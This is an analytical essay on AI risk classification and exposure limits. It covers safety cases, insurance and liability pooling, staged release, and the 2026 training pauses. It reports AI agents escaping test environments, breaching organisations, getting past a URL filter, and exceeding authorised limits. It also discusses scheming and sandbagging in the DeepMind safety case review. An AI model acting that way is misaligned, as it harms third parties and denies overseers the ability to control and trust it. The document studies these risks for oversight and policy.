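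That count does not show whether the scenarios would happen together. If one shared fault set off all 100, there would be a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 100,000 deaths, which is a different severity level from any single entry. The workbook lists correlation as a way that harm spreads, but Wisakanto and colleagues say that the field still needs methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. Until those methods exist, an assessor should add the shared fault as a separate scenario.

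Team assessments have another bias. Members first estimate separately, then compare their reasons where they differ widely, but the workbook keeps the highest remaining estimate. This guards against complacency, but a team of ten will tend to give the same model higher ratings than a team of three, so comparisons between models are most reliable when the teams are similar.

Wisakanto and colleagues released the workbook as an early test version, before publishing full case studies, and they acknowledge that different assessors may reach different risk levels. Using the workbook also takes substantial time and expertise. The main argument for it is that its methods have a long record in other industries, since there are few results with AI yet to support it.

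### Dark speculation

Nobody can estimate the risk from a pathway that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a routine for finding such pathways. The paper distinguishes catastrophes that have happened, catastrophes that people have only imagined, and catastrophes that nobody has imagined. In the routine, one group writes detailed stories of disaster and another estimates their likelihood and cost, which is supposed to keep shrinking the set of unimagined catastrophes.

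Their model is an exercise that the US terrorism insurance programme set for insurers. It described a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreading radioactive caesium over part of the city. It also gave the wind speed and the neighbourhoods affected. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had happened.

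Carpenter and colleagues propose applying this to AI in repeated rounds. An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a story about an AI catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters, who estimate risks for insurance, supplies a probability and an expected loss. The agency combines these with estimates from real events, publishes the story and the figures, and then starts another story. In one sample story, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

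A detailed scenario makes severity easier to estimate. Underwriters asked about "a catastrophic chemical attack" could imagine anything from ten deaths to a million, but if they are asked about an attack on a particular city's subway, they can look up how many people ride it and how many hospital beds are nearby. A good scenario also includes the points where a different action, such as a laboratory checking who uses its equipment, would have prevented the disaster. A regulator can act on those points even if the probability estimate turns out to be worthless.

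Probabilities are much harder to estimate than losses. The Atlanta exercise covered losses but not the chance of an attack, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal. The chance of a bomb at that corner and hour is practically zero, so underwriters would need to know which broader class of attacks the story represents. If ten writers each describe a subway attack and each version is assigned a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, depending on how much the versions overlap.

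Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that speculation improves estimates. The expected yearly loss from an imagined catastrophe is its frequency, λ, multiplied by its average cost, ξ. Someone who relies mainly on past events takes account of only a fraction π of this amount, and so underestimates the loss by:

(1 − π)λξ

If a catastrophe is expected once in 200 years and would cost $10 billion, the expected loss λξ is $50 million a year. If π is 0.2, an analyst who does not speculate counts only $10 million of that and misses the other $40 million.

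The formula measures that error against the speculators' own estimate, so it shows an improvement only if their estimate is about right. If the true expected loss is $50 million but the underwriters put it at $250 million, they are wrong by $200 million, five times as much as the analyst who hardly considered the catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that estimates of imagined events can't be checked against reality, and they allow for errors, but they assume that these errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters have read the same alarming story, or all work in an industry that has never paid such a claim, their estimates are probably all too high or all too low.

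The model also assumes a finite average loss, and its measures of uncertainty require a finite variance. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5 and no maximum has neither. With an exponent of 1.5, it has a finite average but an infinite variance. Adding a maximum loss makes both finite but brings back the problem of choosing that maximum. Speculation can help people discover that an event could be worse than they thought, but it cannot show that they have found the worst possible event.

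Two of the paper's recommendations seem sound whether or not its mathematics holds up. One is to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, since people who invent a disaster may become attached to it. The other is to study several kinds of catastrophe in parallel, so that one vivid story does not take up all the attention. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident about what remains unimagined, and a published list of 200 scenarios could easily encourage the same overconfidence.

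### When to use numbers, scenarios or capabilities

A regulator who has some good estimates, scenarios and test scores needs a rule for choosing between them. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They prefer to base tiers on numerical estimates of likelihood and severity. If that is impossible, they would use scenarios, and they would use capabilities only if scenarios are impossible too.

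Caputo and colleagues see cyber attacks as the main candidate for numerical risk estimates. Companies have long experience of managing these risks, incident reporting systems already exist, and small AI-assisted attacks on weak targets will probably appear before large attacks on strong ones. A tier could then begin at a specified probability of a specified loss. The estimate would take into account the attackers' abilities and the defences around the model as well as the model itself. A released model could therefore move to a higher tier if somebody found a new jailbreak, even if its test scores had not changed.

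They consider loss of control hard to quantify because its outcomes vary so widely, and think that damage to public information or fundamental rights may never fit a numerical scale. For such dangers, representative scenarios would define the tiers, with the full scenario at the top and partial occurrences of the harm in lower tiers.

This could work for a danger that grows gradually. If the full scenario is an election in which most voters cannot tell real news from AI-generated news, then similar confusion in one city would be a partial appearance. The approach works badly for a harm that arrives all at once. An engineered virus may cause no harm until it causes a pandemic, so a regulator would have to define the lower tiers by preparations, such as a group obtaining the necessary equipment. The scenario then begins to resemble a capability threshold, although one that includes the attacker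 as well as the model.

The order of preference is sensible for any single hazard, but it makes tiers hard to compare across hazards. The best-measured hazards get the most informative tiers, while those with the least evidence and perhaps the worst outcomes get tiers based on test scores. A "tier 3" cyber risk might mean $1 billion of expected harm a year, while a "tier 3" biological risk might mean that a model answers certain questions well. A company with money to reduce only one of them could not tell from the labels which to choose. Giving the different kinds of tier different names would help.

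The memo also leaves open how uncertain an estimate must be before assessors abandon it. One possible test is whether the plausible range fits within one or two tiers. A range of $2 billion to $8 billion a year can help assign a model to a tier even if nobody can narrow it further. A range of $1 million to $1 trillion is too wide for that, and averaging the two ends would only hide the uncertainty.

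Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, margins that keep a borderline model out of a tier that is too low. The buffer should be larger when measurements are less accurate, and it should grow as the tiers become more serious. A developer that wants a smaller buffer at a high tier should face a heavier burden of proof. The memo gives no sizes, but this invented example uses expected harm per year:

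| Tier begins at | Buffer | A model enters the tier at an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Factor of 2 | $50 million |
| $1 billion | Factor of 5 | $200 million |
| $10 billion | Factor of 10 | $1 billion |

A model with an estimated harm of $300 million would go into the $1 billion tier, because the estimate could be too low by a factor of five. A buffer like this needs a scale with units, which capability thresholds lack. It also becomes useless if the uncertainty is much wider than the tiers. If estimates at every level could be too low by a factor of 100, a model estimated at $100 million would go into the $10 billion tier. Most capable models would end up there, and the tiers would no longer help anyone decide which models need attention first.

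### Replacing a class with an argument

A safety case uses an argument instead of a risk tier. The developer states a main claim, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm when our staff use it", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and judge each one separately. This suits hazards for which a numerical estimate would be a guess, and it lets a company include evidence that does not fit in a matrix, such as an access control that prevents a model from reaching payment systems.

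In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model can cause severe harm only if it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans and has a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. It then used test results to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked sufficient stealth or awareness.

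If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. This makes the second part stronger than a chain in which every claim must hold. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all being true, a weakness for which Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety cases. If a model has a 90% chance of lacking stealth and an independent 90% chance of lacking awareness, it has a 99% chance of lacking at least one.

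However, the two claims can fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model deliberately did badly on both sets of tests, and that it has both abilities if it did. The chance that it lacks at least one then falls from 99% to about 94%. More tests of the same kind would not help much, just as a third similar filter does little against a fault all the filters share.

### What outside reviewers found

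For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months checking the safety case's argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. It requires reviewers to keep looking for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim, until no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

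Their most important finding for risk classification is that Google DeepMind provided no analysis of criticality, meaning how serious the hazard is and therefore how strong the evidence has to be. Engineers demand more proof for an aircraft's flight controls than for its reading lights. Without this analysis, readers may be unable to judge whether even a good argument in a safety case is good enough.

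The reviewers made their own assessment using the car industry's three ratings: severity, exposure and controllability. Severity was high because the case concerned severe harm. Exposure could also be high if "internal deployment" meant the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. Controllability was uncertain because a scheming model might evade oversight. The reviewers used "exposure" more loosely than the car standard, which ignores how many vehicles carry a system, but their usage suits AI better because it accounts for how far one fault could reach.

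A safety case therefore still depends on severity to decide how much proof to demand. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, and elsewhere it has said that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a scale, a company has to state the one it means. They had to supply their own definition of a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Someone who set the threshold at a million deaths might accept weaker evidence about small acts of sabotage but would need far stronger evidence about the worst outcomes.

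The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike outage happened because ordinary controls let through one faulty update, without anyone hiding anything. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents rather than sabotage. Even so, CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the idea that normal oversight of human staff prevents severe harm, since controls that miss a careless change would probably miss a deliberate one too.

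Barrett and colleagues found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about awareness. The safety case included no proof that the model had not been sandbagging.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to evidence helps explain the difference. They ask whether a result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with stealth fails 5% of the time. If both kinds seemed equally likely beforehand, a failed test raises the chance that the model lacks stealth from 50% to 95%. But if the stealthy model sandbags and fails 80% of the time, the same result raises the chance only to 54%.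 The reviewers tried to score the real evidence this way but decided against reporting numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that tests of a black box, a system assessors can observe only from outside, cannot justify a high-criticality decision by themselves. The tests cover only certain tasks, but the safety claim is about what the model cannot do anywhere. Barrett and colleagues would add evidence about how the company developed the model and handles safety, much as aviation regulators use development assurance for software that nobody can test completely.

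Bloomfield co-wrote both Assurance 2.0 and the review, which unsurprisingly criticizes the case for departing from the structure Assurance 2.0 recommends. Those criticisms deserve less weight than the missing definition and the counterexample, which a reader can check without accepting Assurance 2.0. The reviewers also judged the case by the stricter standard for deployment, though it is unclear whether Google DeepMind used it to decide on a deployment or meant it as research. They praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, which made their criticism possible.

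Wisakanto and colleagues point out that developers who want to complete a safety argument may define the system's use too narrowly and leave out real dangers. Google DeepMind's safety case did not make clear whether it covered harm from simple mistakes, or whether it covered a scheming model that a malicious person was also misusing. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and the software around it. An argument that a model is safe when answering questions in a chat window might not hold when the same model is a payment assistant with access to bank accounts.

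Safety cases also go out of date, partly because of what AI developers do. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the company is working to increase one of the abilities that the model lacks according to the case. Barrett and colleagues therefore want each case to include a list of observations that would invalidate it. For a case like this one, obvious choices would be the model passing a stealth test or gaining a tool that lets it change software on its own.

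## Limiting exposure when severity cannot be estimated

Even a safety case depends on some view of severity. When nobody can estimate severity credibly, a regulator or company can still limit how much there is to lose. Insurers have long done this, because they sell cover against hurricanes and cyber attacks without knowing how bad the worst one could be.

### How insurers handle accumulation

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean many claims from one event, such as a storm that damages every house on a coast. The simplest protection is a policy limit, the most an insurer will pay under one policy. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for software subscriptions that cap usage in a similar way. The seller pays the smaller of the loss and the limit, so its total cost can never exceed the sum of the limits. Under an insurance policy, the customer bears any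 loss above the limit.

Suppose a type of cyber attack always costs at least $50 million, and its losses have a heavy tail with an exponent of 0.5, so attacks that cost 100 times as much are only ten times rarer. An insurer covers losses from such an attack up to $500 million.

| Assumed maximum loss | Average loss per attack | Average insurance payment | Share that others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
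| $1 trillion | $7.1 billion | $265 million | 96% |
| $100 trillion | $71 billion | $266 million | 99.6% |

Raising the assumed maximum loss a hundredfold makes the average loss ten times larger but hardly changes the insurer's average payment, because the policy limit caps what it pays. The insurer can therefore set a price without knowing the worst case if it can estimate how often attacks happen. The limit doesn't protect customers, victims and taxpayers, who still face nearly all of the loss and know no more about its size than before.

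Exclusions remove a whole cause of loss, such as war, from a policy. Insurers also run stress scenarios, in which they describe one event in detail and add up the claims under every policy it would affect. European insurance law requires insurers to hold enough capital to pay claims in all but the worst year in 200. That standard could miss a shared fault expected once in 1,000 years, so stress scenarios are a useful second check.

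Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay up to $200 million of claims from one event after the insurer has paid the first $50 million. If the event costs $400 million, the insurer pays the first $50 million and the last $150 million. Reinsurance spreads the loss more widely, but if a reinsurer covers 20 insurers, all 20 may have insured customers of the same AI model.

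### When selling more policies stops helping

An insurer usually becomes safer as it grows. Suppose each policy has a $1 million limit, a 1 in 100 chance of a full claim each year, and a premium of $20,000. If claims are independent, an insurer with 100 policies has an 8% chance of paying out more than it collects in a year. With 10,000 policies, that chance is practically zero.

If a shared flaw also has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a full claim under every policy, each policy still looks profitable, because its expected cost rises only to about $15,000. But if the flaw causes these claims, the small insurer owes $100 million and the large one owes $10 billion. Each amount equals 50 years of that insurer's premiums, so the larger insurer is no better able to cover its loss.

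Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* of an even worse situation, in which a single loss can dwarf all of an insurer's other business. As the insurer adds policies, its exposure to catastrophe then grows faster than its premiums. With a tail exponent of 0.5 and no coverage limits, the typical total loss grows with the square of the number of claims. An insurer that doubled in size would collect twice the premiums but typically pay four times the losses, even if every claim were independent.

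Policy limits keep any single claim from dwarfing the rest, but they don't protect an insurer against many modest claims arriving together. For that, the insurer has to exclude the shared cause or limit how many users of the same system it covers.

### What insurers do about AI agents

Trout and colleagues offer a blueprint for insuring AI agents, which can act with little human oversight. They list six sources of accumulation and give reasons why some may be less dangerous than they look.

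| Source | How many claims could arise together | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Legal change | One court ruling makes many companies liable | Agreed standards of reasonable care |
| Cloud computing | Three companies provide about 60% of it | Insurers have modelled cloud outages for years |
| Popular applications and tools | A bug reaches every customer of one product | Researchers, not criminals, found most known flaws |
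| Model providers | Three companies supply over 80% of business use | Providers run several kinds of model, and most developers keep a backup from another provider |
| Weaknesses common to all models | One attack works on every agent | Developers patch and replace systems quickly |
| Interaction between agents | Agents set off failures in one another | No such failure has lasted long so far |

The backups may help less than this suggests, because there is evidence that models from different providers share many mistakes. The last row is also only weakly reassuring, since Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full time.

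Insurers currently manage these dangers with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data, test systems regularly and agree on standards. That forecast deserves some caution because the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a market. The authors disclose this interest where they compare the company's standard with rival standards.

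Exclusions are spreading faster than new cover. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI, so insurers had not charged for it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI.

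Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August, with no state-approved product to replace the lost cover, though the count does not show how many businesses are affected. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, wrote that the exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies and warned that most brokers' clients had not checked their policies.

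The replacement cover is small. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while the largest developers would buy billions of dollars' worth. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the newspaper that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

An exclusion leaves the loss with the policyholder. If a flawed model causes thefts at 1,000 firms whose insurers exclude AI, the insurers survive, but the firms have to cover the losses themselves. Exclusions may still reduce harm if firms that know they are uninsured give their agents less freedom. They can also lead to long disputes. To apply an exclusion for faults in the underlying model, an insurer has to show that the model, rather than the customer's setup, caused the loss, which may be impossible without detailed logs.

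Insurers, like lawmakers, have to define a single event. Suppose a software company's policy covers up to $10 million per event with no yearly limit, and one flaw costs 30 of its customers $2 million each. The insurer owes $10 million if this is one event and $60 million if it is 30. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers in 2001 counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify what links losses together, such as one faulty dataset, instead of relying on time and place. Specifying the link would also help clarify the term "single incident" in the laws of California and New York.

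### Sharing the largest losses

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, divides the cost of a reactor accident into layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million. All reactor operators then contribute to a second layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $13 billion. This figure changes with inflation and the number of reactors, and at the maximum charge set in 2023, about $158 million per reactor, 95 reactors would owe about $15 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further damage.

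The scheme lets insurers and operators take part without estimating the worst accident, because each knows the most it can owe. Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI, in which private insurers cover the first layer of losses, developers collectively cover the second and the government covers the last.

Capping liability can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $200 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if insurers and operators together owe at most $15.5 billion, the measure saves them only $1.55 million a year in expected liability. If the accident would also destroy a $10 billion reactor, their expected saving rises to $2.55 million a year, which is still less than the measure costs.

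One reply is that bankruptcy already caps liability. A company with $15 billion in assets cannot pay $200 billion whatever the law says, so abolishing the cap would barely change its incentives. This argument works well for a start-up but poorly for a developer whose parent company is worth trillions. A better reply is that the government can require developers to follow safety rules and make payments in return for its promise. Trout and colleagues contrast Price-Anderson, which has earned the government modest net revenue, with the federal terrorism insurance programme, a plain subsidy that some evidence suggests has encouraged carelessness.

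Pooling also gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect plants and a customer-owned insurer that charged safer plants lower premiums. Serious incidents then fell sharply, although regulators also tightened their rules, so insurance does not explain the whole fall. An AI pool would have fewer members to share the cost. Five developers would each owe $2.6 billion towards a $13 billion layer, perhaps just after the same disaster had cut the value of all five.

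*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm instead of just moving the cost. Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can counter this by charging careless customers more, inspecting customers, making them bear part of each loss, or refusing to insure them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

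They have the most room to do so when companies are already taking too little care. A developer with $20 billion in assets may ignore the last $80 billion of a possible $100 billion liability. Races for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout can also lead companies to take too little care. Trout expects less benefit for small risks and faulty products, because companies already lose customers over those.

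Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement that the few leading developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised mutual. No developer could rely solely on an insurer that it owns itself. A broad requirement to hold some AI insurance would be less effective, since companies could meet it with cheap cover for routine mistakes.

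Insurers can correct incentives only up to the amount they cover. If a developer insures $2 billion of a possible $100 billion loss, its premium reflects only the danger of losing the first $2 billion. Inspections can still prevent larger disasters that begin the same way as smaller ones, as a cyber attack might. They are less likely to help with a disaster that has no smaller version.

### Limits on release and reliance

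Staged release limits how many people can use a model before its developer has learned how it behaves. Suppose a developer has had the same number of users for T days without a harmful event. If it then multiplies the number of users by g, the 3/n rule for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of 3g/T harmful events a day. After a 30-day stage, a tenfold expansion could bring up to one event a day, while a doubling could bring up to one every five days. The bound depends on the length of the stage and the size of the expansion, because the number of users cancels out.

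This calculation needs no estimate of severity, but it assumes independent failures and similar users at every stage. An attacker who has found a flaw may wait for the full release. One user may be enough to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, so who the users are matters more than how many there are. A developer that publishes a model for download cannot return to an earlier stage.

Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview reduced exposure for most people by giving a few defenders early access, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026 with the model's help, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

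A regulator can also limit how much of a critical service depends on one model. Suppose several AI models sort a region's emergency calls, and each can handle 25% more than its usual load. If one fails, the others can take over its calls only if it handled no more than a fifth of the total, because models that usually handle four-fifths of the calls can handle at most 1.25 times that, which is all of them. The regulator can set this cap by measuring spare capacity, without estimating how many people would die if the whole service stopped.

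Such a cap has to count underlying models rather than brands, so that two products built on the same model fall under one limit. A rule requiring diversity should also test whether different models fail on the same calls, and allow for the everyday mistakes that a weaker second model may add. Trout and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same providers, so regulators would also need new data.

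### Agent limits and population limits

In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study fleets of financial agents that share a model. They calculate one agent's expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage can spread. For a fleet, they show that the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, cannot fall below a minimum set by the shared model, however many agents there are.

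The copies of one AI system discussed earlier illustrate the floor. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. These are the average shares of a fleet that fail in the worst 1% of years.

| Agents in the fleet | If they fail independently | If one shared fault fails all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.11% | 10% |

Limiting what each agent may do does not limit total exposure if the number of agents can grow. Under the earlier cap of $5,000 a day in unapproved payments, a million agents could lose $5 billion in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit on the whole population's unapproved payments would fix the daily total, for example at $50 million. The million agents would then have $50 each, or most of them would need human approval to make payments.

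Growth in a fleet of agents can also make an attack more likely. Suppose it costs a criminal $1 million to find a flaw that yields $1,000 from each agent. Attacking 500 agents would lose money, while attacking 10,000 would bring in $10 million. Nagaraj and Lee find that the floor rises with the size of the fleet when the attacker's payoff grows with it but the cost of the attack does not. They also find that firms spend too little on prevention because each ignores the danger its agents create for others.

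The paper concludes that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that regulators need to limit shared dependence on any one model beforehand. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on the assumption that review cannot stop the harmful action in time. The assumption is realistic for an instant transfer to a criminal, but a bank can hold large payments for a day, which makes some of them reversible. The paper also uses illustrative numbers, so it shows why a population limit might be necessary but not where to set one.

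### A risk budget for several developers

A shared risk budget applies a population limit across companies. A regulator might take the earlier limit for a single model, 1 in 5,000 a year for added attacks that kill 50 or more people, and apply it to all developers together. Five developers with equal shares could each add 1 in 25,000 a year. If a sixth joined, each share would fall to 1 in 30,000. This would prevent risk from slowly building up as each company compares its new model only with those already available.

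But the budget depends on the same unreliable estimates as a limit on one model does. A regulator could instead ration something it can count, such as the number of agents that may move money or change power-station software without approval. Companies could trade their allowances so that these went to the most valuable uses.

Counting agents is an imperfect way to limit exposure, because 1,000 highly capable agents may be more dangerous than 10,000 simple ones. The regulator could require several allowances for a more capable agent, but it would then have to judge roughly how much more dangerous that agent is. Such a budget would not bind foreign developers or people who run downloaded models privately, unless governments agreed to share it.

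### Precaution and the least bad worst case

The strict precautionary rule forbids an activity until its developer has shown that it is safe. Putting the burden of proof on the developer suits hazards that outsiders cannot measure. Taken literally, the rule would stop almost everything, because testing cannot rule out every failure. Compton's limit for the first nuclear test was less strict, because it allowed a very small chance of catastrophe.

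A decision-maker using minimax picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which does not require proof of safety. In this invented example, a developer has three options, with gains and losses in billions of dollars.

| Option | All goes well | Safeguards fail | Attackers get a rival model first | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +100 | −500 | −20 | −500 |
| Release to vetted users | +40 | −50 | −30 | −50 |
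| Delay for a year | 0 | 0 | −80 | −80 |

Minimax picks the release to vetted users. It requires no probabilities, which is useful when nobody has credible ones, but it would give the same answer even if the $500 billion loss had a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone maximizing expected value over only the first two outcomes would release the model to everyone if the safeguards had less than about a 12% chance of failing.

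The minimax choice also depends on which outcomes are listed. If the rival model is left out, delay has the least bad worst case. Delay would also be the minimax choice if failed safeguards could cost $90 billion even with vetted users. Because minimax requires ranking the worst cases, it cannot be used to choose between two options whose possible losses nobody can bound.

Both rules therefore face the objection that delay can also cause harm. Keeping Claude Mythos Preview from everyone would have postponed many of the Firefox repairs. Delaying a useful medical model by a year could lead to more deaths than an accident with it. The strict precautionary rule can even forbid every option if nobody can show that waiting is safe either.

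Estimates of forgone benefits can be as speculative as estimates of harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company calculates that good AI insurance could be worth about $200 billion to the US economy in ten years' time. It starts from the International Monetary Fund's projection that AI will raise output by up to 5.4%, then assumes that insurance would change the country's score on an AI readiness index. The company chose the size of that change, so the $200 billion figure mostly reflects its own assumption.

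Defenders of precaution can better reply that a developer that waits can still release its model next month, but it cannot recall a downloaded model or a pathogen. This is a reason to prefer short delays, in which developers are likely to learn something, to indefinite ones. Suppose a six-month delay costs $6 billion in lost benefits, there is a 1 in 100 chance of a serious hidden fault, and the extra tests would catch half of such faults. The delay is worth its cost if the fault would do more than $1.2 trillion of damage. If the chance is 1 in 10, the threshold falls to $120 billion. A regulator then only has to judge whether the harm could plausibly exceed that threshold, which is easier than estimating the harm.

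### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after AI agents got out of test environments, and neither had to estimate how much harm the next escape might do.

On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. It later imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had tightened network access and expanded monitoring. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

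OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a URL filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI halted the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

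The pauses show that a company can act on a simple sign of danger, such as an agent reaching a system it should not, without rating the event's severity. The September escape seems to have done little damage, so a rule based on harm already done might not have triggered a pause. But a pause cannot prevent harm done before it begins. The Hugging Face attack had been over for a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable cause.

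The condition for resuming is also weak, because OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough, and it loses money and time while it waits. A firmer rule would specify in advance which events stop which work, and would require an outside reviewer to confirm that the new safeguards block the route the agent used. Even then, the pause would limit only one company's exposure, and a rival with the same weakness could keep training.
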